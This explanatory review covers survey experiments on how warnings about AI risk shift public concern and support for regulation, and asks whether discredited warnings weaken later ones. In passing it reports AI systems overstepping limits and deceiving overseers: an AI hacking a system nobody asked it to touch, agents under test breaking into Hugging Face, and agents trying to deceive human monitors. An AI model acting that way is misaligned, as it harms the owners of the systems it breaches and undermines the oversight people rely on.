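# Survey experiments on AI risk messages and discredited warnings

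## Survey experiments and the cry-wolf question in AI warnings

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen respondents a text, image or video, ask everyone the same questions afterwards, and compare the answers. In studies of public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI), the text may be a warning, such as an argument that AI could escape human control or an account of an AI system that broke its rules in a test. The questions measure how worried people are and which policies they would support. These experiments show how a single warning affects opinion at the moment people read it. It is harder to learn how people respond to a new warning after deciding that an earlier one was false or overblown, and people who work on AI disagree about how much to worry about this.

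### How a survey experiment works

*10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the political science research network EGAP, explains that the researcher randomly assigns respondents to two or more conditions, so that any difference between the groups' answers reflects the difference in conditions plus some random noise. In the simplest design, a treatment group reads the warning and a control group reads nothing or an unrelated text of similar length. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read about AI dangers are probably more worried than people who don't, so comparing the two would mix up the effect of the article with the worry that led people to open it.

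The teaching notes *Survey Experiments* distinguish random assignment, which lets researchers infer cause and effect, from representative sampling, which lets them generalise to a population. An experiment on 1,000 students can therefore show that a warning changed those students' answers without showing whether retired electricians would react the same way.

The treatment effect for one person is the difference between the answer they gave after reading the warning and the answer they would have given without it. Nobody can observe both answers, so researchers compare group averages. In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people, half of them after reading the warning, answer the question "How concerned are you that AI could cause serious harm?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

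| Answer | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 14% |
| Mean | 3.05 | 3.26 |

The control mean is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.05. The treatment mean, calculated the same way, is 3.26, so the estimated treatment effect is 0.21 points. With 500 people in each group and answers spread as they are here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.35, which excludes zero. With only 50 in each group, the interval for the same difference would run from about −0.23 to 0.65, and the researchers could not rule out that the warning had no effect.

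An effect of 0.21 is a difference between group averages, so we can infer little from it about any particular reader. The scale has only whole steps, so no one could have become 0.21 points more worried. Perhaps 21 readers in 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were, or perhaps more than 21 moved up and some moved down.

Survey experiments require little. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* lists the minimum as an outcome measured after the treatment, in enough treated and untreated respondents. Asking people directly how a warning affected them would be simpler still, but people are bad at identifying what caused their own opinions, and some will give the answer that makes them look sensible.

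Two of the weaknesses on EGAP's list matter a great deal for surveys about AI. One is pretreatment, which happens when respondents have met similar messages before the survey begins. If the control group has already absorbed the warning from the news, the two groups will give similar answers even if the warning changed many minds when people first heard it. This is a serious problem for surveys run in the autumn of 2026, because in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all spoke publicly of grave dangers within days of one another, as ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* recounts. The other weakness is that answers to a questionnaire may not reflect how people respond in ordinary life. EGAP cites work by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, who ran survey experiments and field experiments in the same setting in Brazil and found very different effects of information about corruption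 on support for incumbent politicians.

### Misalignment and its demonstrations

Many of these warnings concern misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Linnea Laestadius, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, discussed the idea in a September 2026 radio interview with Kokal, *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*. She described it as a question of whether AI systems do what people want in the way people want it done. Her example was a system that was given a harmless task and took the quickest route to finishing it, which involved hacking into something nobody had asked it to touch. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or bearing anyone ill will.

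A misalignment demonstration is a test or incident in which an AI system visibly behaves in a misaligned way. Researchers construct some demonstrations on purpose, while others happen when a routine evaluation goes wrong, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Demonstrations give the public something more concrete than arguments about future AI, but they also give critics more to attack, because somebody wrote the instructions, chose the environment and decided which safeguards to leave in place.

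### The cry-wolf chain

The cry-wolf hypothesis has four steps. Someone issues a warning, and people respond with some concern. Something then discredits the warning, so the audience sees it as false, exaggerated or badly founded. The audience loses trust in the person who gave the warning or in the whole subject. As a result, the next warning raises concern less than it otherwise would have. In the numerical example, a message that could have raised concern by 0.21 points raises it by less.

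The cry-wolf idea comes from research on hazard alarms, where researchers worry that people who have experienced false alarms for storms or floods will ignore a real one.

People in AI circles often present this chain as a parable. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short online essay, imagines shepherds who have spotted a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they shout, the villagers will picture a beast that could eat them all, find a tiny animal, decide that the shepherds lied, and not listen the next time. The shepherds told the truth, but they lose the villagers' trust because the villagers imagined something much worse than they meant. People who make misalignment demonstrations face the same problem when a modest laboratory finding reaches the public as a story about the end of the world.

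At the third step, distrust may stay with one company or spread to everyone who talks about the danger. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) shows how far it can spread. He groups warnings of extinction and mass unemployment with Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would vanish within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's promises about the metaverse and Elon Musk's about Mars. Some of these were alarms and others were boasts, and they came from different people about different technologies, but Jones attributes them all to "Tech Bros". If the public does the same, a careful researcher can lose credibility because of someone else's forecast.

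### How a warning loses its credit

A warning is most plainly discredited when the predicted harm doesn't come. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release, then later released it. An April 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, recalls that nothing followed except more curiosity about the company. The column uses GPT-2 to cast doubt on Anthropic's newer warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous to distribute widely because it could find unknown flaws in software, even though a few lines earlier it calls Anthropic's evidence unsettling. This is an example of one writer doubting a new warning because of an old one, but it can't show that readers reason the same way. The comparison is also a little unfair, because OpenAI's worry in 2019 was chiefly that people would use GPT-2 to produce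 misinformation, a far smaller claim than the warnings critics now compare it with.

Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits. The first of January 2000 passed quietly, and many people remember the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing. The Mythos case could end the same way. Anthropic gave only a small set of vetted companies access to the model and worked with technology firms to fix the security flaws it could exploit. If no wave of attacks follows, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was always slight.

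Exaggeration is a third way a warning can lose credit, and it can do so well before anyone could know whether the harm will arrive. Jones complains that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within about a decade at 10%, and that journalists repeated the number without asking for evidence. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, from September 2026, makes a similar complaint more sympathetically, arguing that such percentages are guesses and that the percent sign makes them look like calculations.

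Critics can also criticize how a test was run. According to ABC News, the autonomous cyberattacks that AI companies disclosed in 2026 all occurred after testers had removed safeguards to find the systems' limits. A sceptic can argue that such tests reveal little about products with safeguards in place. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology drew the opposite lesson from the same incidents, telling ABC News that the agents had tried to deceive their human monitors and had pursued a goal outside the expected bounds of the test. Both interpretations are consistent with the same facts, so an experimenter could discredit a demonstration without telling respondents anything false.

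The last way to discredit a warning is to question the warner's motives, and in 2026 it was the most common. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported in June that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said the companies' talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing", since both had just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing. By October, Serazio (2026) was arguing in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Big Technology doubts that the warnings are marketing, because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses that could cost the companies revenue and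 spoil their listings.

An accusation about motives can discredit a warning even if nothing in the warning is false. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and suggested that the spectre of an all-powerful AI suits technology firms. He argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He allows that motives matter where they bear on the credibility of the advice. A company's interest in its own share price might well qualify, so the accusation has some force against executives but less against academics who own no shares.

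Different ways of discrediting a warning probably do different kinds of damage. A hidden motive makes the warner look dishonest. A flawed test makes the evidence look weak, though the researcher who ran it may still seem honest. A harm that never arrives may persuade people that the danger itself is small. An experiment that uses a single "discredited warning" therefore tests only one of these, and its result may not hold for the others.

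### What people in the debate fear

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing new systems, the world carried on, and people were starting to discount the predictions. Jones, writing on 8 October 2026, thinks inflated claims have left citizens suspicious and unsure what to believe. Neither offers a measurement of this effect. Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI voiced a related unease on 21 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, urged a distinction between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that anyone who shouts can expect others to shout back. He was more concerned with the quality of the argument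 than with how people would receive the next warning.

In an essay written after mid-2025 on her blog, *world spirit sock stack*, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace argues that the fear of crying wolf also does harm. The boy in the fable lied, but she notes that people now apply the phrase to anyone who raised an honest alarm about something that turned out fine, and treat even one such alarm as a disgrace. Several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. Her first instinct was to assure them that she remembered no such thing, but she came to think this reply conceded too much, because it accepted that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She argues that this standard leads people who see real risks to keep quiet and save their one permitted alarm for a danger nobody could deny.

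Grace argues that if losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 1 in 100. A shepherd who warns right at that threshold will be wrong 99 times for every time he is right. Most good warnings about rare disasters should therefore be false alarms, and a record of false alarms is weak evidence against the person who gave the warnings. Grace recognizes that the same reasoning could excuse an alarmist forever, so she proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them properly.

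The calculation is different for a neighbour who loses only 10 when the wolf comes and still loses 1 by getting out of bed. He should answer only alarms with a better than 1 in 10 chance of being real. He may be right to stay in bed while the shepherd is right to shout, and in that case his weaker response is sensible discounting. A practical objection to Grace is that even if the public is wrong to punish unfulfilled warnings, a warner who knows it will do so has reason to save credibility for the occasion that matters most.

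Whether holding back a warning is prudent or needless depends on how much a discredited warning weakens the response to the next one. If the drop is large, a researcher with a frightening but ambiguous test result has a reason to wait for firmer evidence, but if it is small, waiting protects little and deprives the public of information. Survey experiments are well suited to measuring the first step in this process, the response to a single warning. Do any existing ones test a later step?

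## Whether reading AI risk arguments raises concern

Most experiments on arguments about AI catastrophe show people one warning, or one batch of warnings, and question them immediately afterwards. They don't test how discrediting a warning affects responses to the next one. The results still matter for the cry-wolf question, because a discredited warning can only weaken people's response to later warnings if they respond to such warnings in the first place. Randomised experiments suggest that reading about the dangers of AI does raise concern, usually by a modest amount. Studies with no comparison group tend to report bigger changes, and part of the gap probably comes from their design.

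### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The experiments tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Distraction would be a different problem from the cry-wolf effect, because it could happen even if a warning were true and nobody doubted it, since people can only worry about so much at once.

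Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each respondent to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article. One saw only existential threats, another only present-day harms, and the third only AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They recruited respondents through Prolific, which supplies survey participants online, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The February experiment had 3,000 American respondents, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Each person could take part only once, which kept earlier headlines from influencing later answers but also meant that no respondent saw a second warning.

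The questions changed during the project. In February respondents rated each problem by "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" it. The researchers came to suspect that this wording mixed several judgements, since someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity, think it very unlikely, and agree that it would be terrible. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact, and measured capability on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale.

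The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines that the article reports, measured against the control group.

| What respondents rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
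| | June | 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

After reading about catastrophe, people rated AI as more capable of causing it. The rise on the five-point scale was 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. On the ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, which is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 6% for the June result on the five-point scale.

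Adjusted p-values are needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they wrote them down before collecting the data. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant, so about one test in twenty of an ineffective treatment will pass by chance. If all 69 hypotheses were false, we would still expect three or four to pass (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 97%. An adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests, so readers can still use the 0.05 threshold. The rise on the ten-point scale has a raw p-value of 0.04, which would be significant in a study with a single hypothesis, but its adjusted p-value is 0.25. The two results on the five-point scale remain clearly significant after adjustment.

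One estimate in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the significance threshold. June's experiment was larger, and each respondent rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, which should give steadier answers. Its estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, of about −0.2 to 0.4. June's data are therefore compatible with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's.

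In February, the extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, although they had seen nothing about bias or misinformation. The June estimates point in the same direction but are not statistically significant after the correction. Perhaps any bad news about AI lowers people's opinion of the whole technology. If so, distrust could similarly spread from one topic to another after a warning fails, though the experiments did not test that.

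Respondents rated immediate harms above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact. In the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. That fits the evidence better than the flat denial in the research article's title.

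The experiments are a limited measure of what warnings do. The control group read nothing, so the effect of the extinction headlines includes any effect of reading five items about AI of any sort. The clearest results concern capability, the judgement that Hoes and Gilardi themselves found hard to interpret. The main text gives no estimate of how the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of existential harm, so readers may have decided that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it more likely to do so. The researchers also asked whether people supported or would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they asked about AI governance, but the main text gives no results for these questions.

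### From concern to support for regulation

An experiment that American researchers ran in May 2024 did report on policy. They surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel whose members matched the United States census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then answered the questions, while the others first read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, policing and schools. On schools, the benefits article promised personalised learning, while the risks article warned that pupils might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The risks described were mostly everyday ones, far less severe than human extinction.

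Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 7. The risks article lowered their expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risks article also increased the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008), about a quarter of its effect on expectations. The benefits article had no significant effect on the importance of regulation. The risks article reduced trust that science solves more problems than it creates (by 0.22 points) and increased agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI (by 0.31).

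The researchers removed anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, but the control group had no article to read. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 877 who read about risks and 829 who read about benefits. Because the rule removed impatient readers only from the article groups, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. At best, the effects describe people who read a warning, and many people who come across one don't read it.

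The published effects on views about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks are identical to the effects on support for developing AI (0.24 for the benefits article and −0.67 for the risks article). This looks like a copying error, though it could be a coincidence, so it is safer to rely on the other outcomes.

These effects may have been larger than earlier ones because the message was longer. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested a single sentence, accompanied by pictures, which warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a positive one. A page gives people much more to think about than a sentence does, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

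More recent experiments have varied what people read and then measured their views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that telling a sample of Americans about AI's environmental benefits reduced their support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a dissertation experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared emotional appeals.

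Other research shows that people who worry about AI want more regulation, which is weaker evidence than showing that warnings increase support for it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025. The 14,239 respondents, from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and those who saw AI as risky preferred safety most strongly. The experiment randomised the proposals but not people's fears. A general distrust of technology could make someone both fear AI and favour strict rules, in which case raising the fear might not change the policy view.

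Respondents in all seven countries already supported regulation, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A warning has less room to raise support that is already high, which could partly explain the small effect on regulation in May 2024. High support also makes a cry-wolf effect harder to detect with a general question about regulation. If a new warning adds only 0.21 points, an earlier discredited warning can remove at most about that much before the new one starts to lower support. Answers to questions about costly or specific measures would probably vary more. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential threats, has found that people who already count AI among the likely causes of human extinction often support a government-mandated pause, and that some other people do too.

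### Experts and the wider public

People who already know a lot about a subject may respond differently to an argument about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, showed arguments about AI risk to people who work on AI. (P(doom) means the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey software then randomly assigned each of them a short text to read, and they rated the statements again.

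Three of the texts were warnings by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, whose essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* deals largely with technologies other than AI; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid scenario of the near future. The baseline was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence. After reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should worry about them, but the changes weren't statistically significant. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

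Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a single reading doesn't easily change. In his data, experts who believe AI will remain a controllable tool also tend to believe that people can always turn it off, while others see future systems as agents that will try to preserve themselves. Those worldviews may well be hard to change, but his sample is too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Given how widely the experts' answers varied, a study comparing answers after the reading would need roughly 350 readers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 points, similar to the one that Hoes and Gilardi found. Using each person's earlier answers would reduce that number, but not to 22.

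If an irritating text drove away some of the 24 people who dropped out, the experts who remained would look more receptive than the group that started. One respondent complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending lines on a graph into the future. A critic could use these complaints about evidence and reasoning to discredit a warning among specialists without claiming that any prediction had failed.

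In September 2024 Katja Grace, whose essay on shepherds and false alarms defends honest warners, described a much more casual survey of the American public. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, she and Nathan Young polled about 570 people in four rounds, the largest of which had 500 people. Respondents gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling they found it, and gave the probability again. The arguments came from the list in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly competent AI systems with goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future.

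In the main round, 20% of respondents raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. Grace and Young also included a control argument, which they introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which only described AI's likely contribution to making music. It was among the weakest at raising probabilities, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Either they read carelessly or they took "compelling" to mean something other than "this should worry me more". In both cases, a rating of how convincing a warning seemed is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed people's views.

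The argument from expert opinion had the worst result. Respondents read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the median starting answer was 11%. A reader of the post guessed that the experts' figure lowered the estimates of respondents who had started above it. If so, a sincere warning can lower concern among people who already thought the risk was higher, and an average across all readers would combine their decrease with other people's increase.

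In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probabilities, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the second and fourth rounds they left the counterarguments out, and probabilities rose overall. Differences between the groups might account for some of the reversal, because they compared separate rounds instead of assigning people at random to see counterarguments or not. The first round's sample of 40 people is also very small, and AI Impacts calls the work a "small and scrappy poll". Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a one-sided text will have the same effect in a debate where critics respond.

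### Studies that ask before and after

In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a message, with no randomised comparison group. This design is cheap and compares each person with themselves. But any change caused by something else between the two answers gets counted as an effect of the message.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports a study that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Existential Risk Observatory. Ten groups of 50 people, from the United States and the Netherlands, each watched a video or read an article about AI risk, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a *Vox* explainer. Before and after, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events most likely to cause human extinction, and an item counted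 as raising a person's awareness if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By that measure, the items raised awareness in 40% of people on average, with a range from 26% to 64%. *AI x-risk in the news*, a post on a later round of surveys, reports that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out people who moved in the other direction. When people answer a question twice, some will give a higher answer the second time and others a lower one for no particular reason. In the AI Impacts survey, 20% of people moved up and 15% moved down, so counting only the increases would have overstated the effect of the arguments. A commenter on Otto's post raised this objection, and he replied that the full paper also examined the average change. That average, 6.8 percentage points, is the better figure. Another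 commenter, Peter Wildeford, pointed out that people on Prolific, which supplied the sample, are unusually liberal and educated.

Noah Wilson wanted to know whether public outreach on AI safety could work, and his study relied even more on self-reports. He randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of four short texts, which included a summary of expert worries and a story in which humans gradually lose control. He had no control group and did not ask for opinions beforehand. He asked people afterwards how the reading had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Seventy-nine said they had become more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. Twenty of the respondents were his friends and family.

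This is self-reported change, with the weakness that EGAP's guide describes. Someone who was worried all along may say that the text made them more worried because they agree with it. Wilson assigned the texts at random, so he could compare their effects, but he found no significant difference between them. He also calculated an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 for concern and took it to mean that the material had a moderate impact on readers. But Cohen's f measures how much the four groups' averages differed, so it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount. The self-reported 79% is therefore the study's only evidence that reading changed concern.

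In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event on 11 March 2026 in which they both took part. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

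Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The researchers could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

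The change depended heavily on how much people said they had known beforehand. The breakdown excludes the one attendee who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
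| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events change newcomers' views most. This is plausible, and pretreatment would produce this pattern. But they asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might underestimate how much they had known, while people who hadn't might overestimate it. Asking at the start would have avoided this problem. The apparent fall among experts is based on two people.

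Self-selection also limits the result, because everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Their average estimate before Soares spoke was 50.5%, whereas AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Such an audience may be unusually willing to listen, so the change could overstate the effect the talk would have on a random sample of Americans. It could also understate that effect, because people who start near 50% have less room to raise their estimates. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results would make it look more persuasive than it was.

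### Why the results differ so much

Wilson's 79% is far above the 33% of the Harvard audience who raised their estimates after an hour of discussion and the 20% who did so in the AI Impacts poll. The comparison is rough because the texts and the people differed, but the format of the question probably accounts for a lot of the gap. Asking people whether a text changed them encourages them to say yes, whereas asking for an estimate twice records a change only if their two numbers differ.

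Respondents can usually tell what the study is about. A demand effect occurs when they change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. The guess is easy in a before-and-after study, because the same question appears twice within a few minutes with a warning in between. Some people will raise their answer to oblige, and in a lecture hall they may also feel some loyalty to a speaker they have just applauded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and hope that anonymous polling reduced it. The p-value for their main result is below 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise in estimates, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or were just being polite.

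The Existential Risk Observatory's survey had no comparison group, so its results can't show which of these possibilities is closer to the truth. The Observatory could have asked another 500 people the same extinction question before and after they read an article about gardening. If their average had risen from 13.5% to 16.5%, three of the 6.8 points would have come from being asked again and 3.8 from the warning. If their average had not changed, the warning would account for all 6.8 points.

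Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects entirely. People who read five headlines about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could also guess the theme, while the control group had no such clue. Some of the 0.25 points may therefore come from answers meant to please the researchers. A better control text hints at the same expected answer as the warning without containing its argument. The AI Impacts argument about music does this, since the survey presented it as a reason for alarm. Researchers can also ask the outcome questions only once, or hide them among questions on other subjects.

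Some biases in a before-and-after study can hide a rise in concern. Many people like to be consistent, and may repeat an initial estimate of 10% even if a warning has troubled them. In the AI Impacts poll 65% of answers stayed the same, and at Harvard 61% did. The Harvard survey also offered ranges up to 20 points wide, so a person whose estimate rose from 42% to 55% would have recorded no change. Before-and-after results therefore shouldn't all be treated as exaggerated by some fixed amount. But the pressures to report a rise seem stronger when an organisation that wants to raise alarm runs the study, and the Observatory, Wilson and Soares all wanted the message to work.

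### How long the effect lasts

The surveys above measured concern within minutes of the warning. Readers may later forget the argument, or they may read more and grow more worried. Field lists the lack of any long-term measure among his study's limitations, and Otto says the Observatory did not investigate how long its effect lasted. He adds that previous research has found about half of such effects tend to persist. If that held for the Observatory's result, a rise of about 3.4 percentage points would remain, but nobody checked this on its respondents. The write-ups of Hoes and Gilardi's study and the May 2024 experiment on news articles describe no follow-up either.

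Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a blog post about an older experiment, reports the only follow-up on AI arguments. The experiment compared essays on AI risk and surveyed readers again after a month. One essay was "anomalously bad at maintaining its gains", which implies that the others kept more of theirs, though the blogger warned that the differences between essays might be noise. This is weak evidence that an essay's immediate effect doesn't reliably predict its effect a month later.

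How long an effect lasts matters more for the cry-wolf effect than for a single warning, because months or years can separate a failed prediction from the next alarm. An earlier warning can affect a person's response to a new one only if they remember it, or at least its reputation. They might forget the argument within a week but remember for years that somebody raised a false alarm.

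## Theme, tone and wording of the message

A warning about AI might describe human extinction or lost jobs, and it might try to frighten readers or tell them that governments can still prevent the harm. Researchers have compared warnings that differ in theme, tone, length and wording, though seldom in the same experiment. These choices matter for the cry-wolf effect because a more alarming warning may raise more concern but also give critics more to attack.

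### Fear, hope and credibility

The most direct test of tone is the dissertation experiment on emotional appeals, which a master's student at the University of Oxford ran with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles, which she wrote herself to keep them comparable. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with the risks and ended with the efforts. Readers also reported which emotions they had felt, so she could check whether the fear article frightened them.

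Respondents rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

The student also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among those who read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, even though the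 question included a short summary of opinions about the idea. Both the fear and hope articles slightly increased people's stated intention to read more about AI risks and talk about them.

To explain these results, the student used mediation analysis, which tests whether a message changes an intermediate feeling or belief and whether that feeling or belief predicts the final answer. The fear article frightened people, and frightened people rated the risk higher. But readers also found it less credible, which lowered their ratings, so its total effect was smaller than the fear alone would have produced. Readers who believed regulation would work were more likely to support it. The hope article scored better on both credibility and the perceived effectiveness of regulation, which helps to explain how it did about as well as the fear article while causing less fear.

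The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effects. The student randomised which article people read but only measured how credible they found it, so people who already feared AI could have been more likely both to find the article credible and to support regulation. A general distrust of technology could similarly explain the link in Lundgren and Tallberg's data. A better test would give people the same article with and without reputable sources. Each tone also had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible. The student warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

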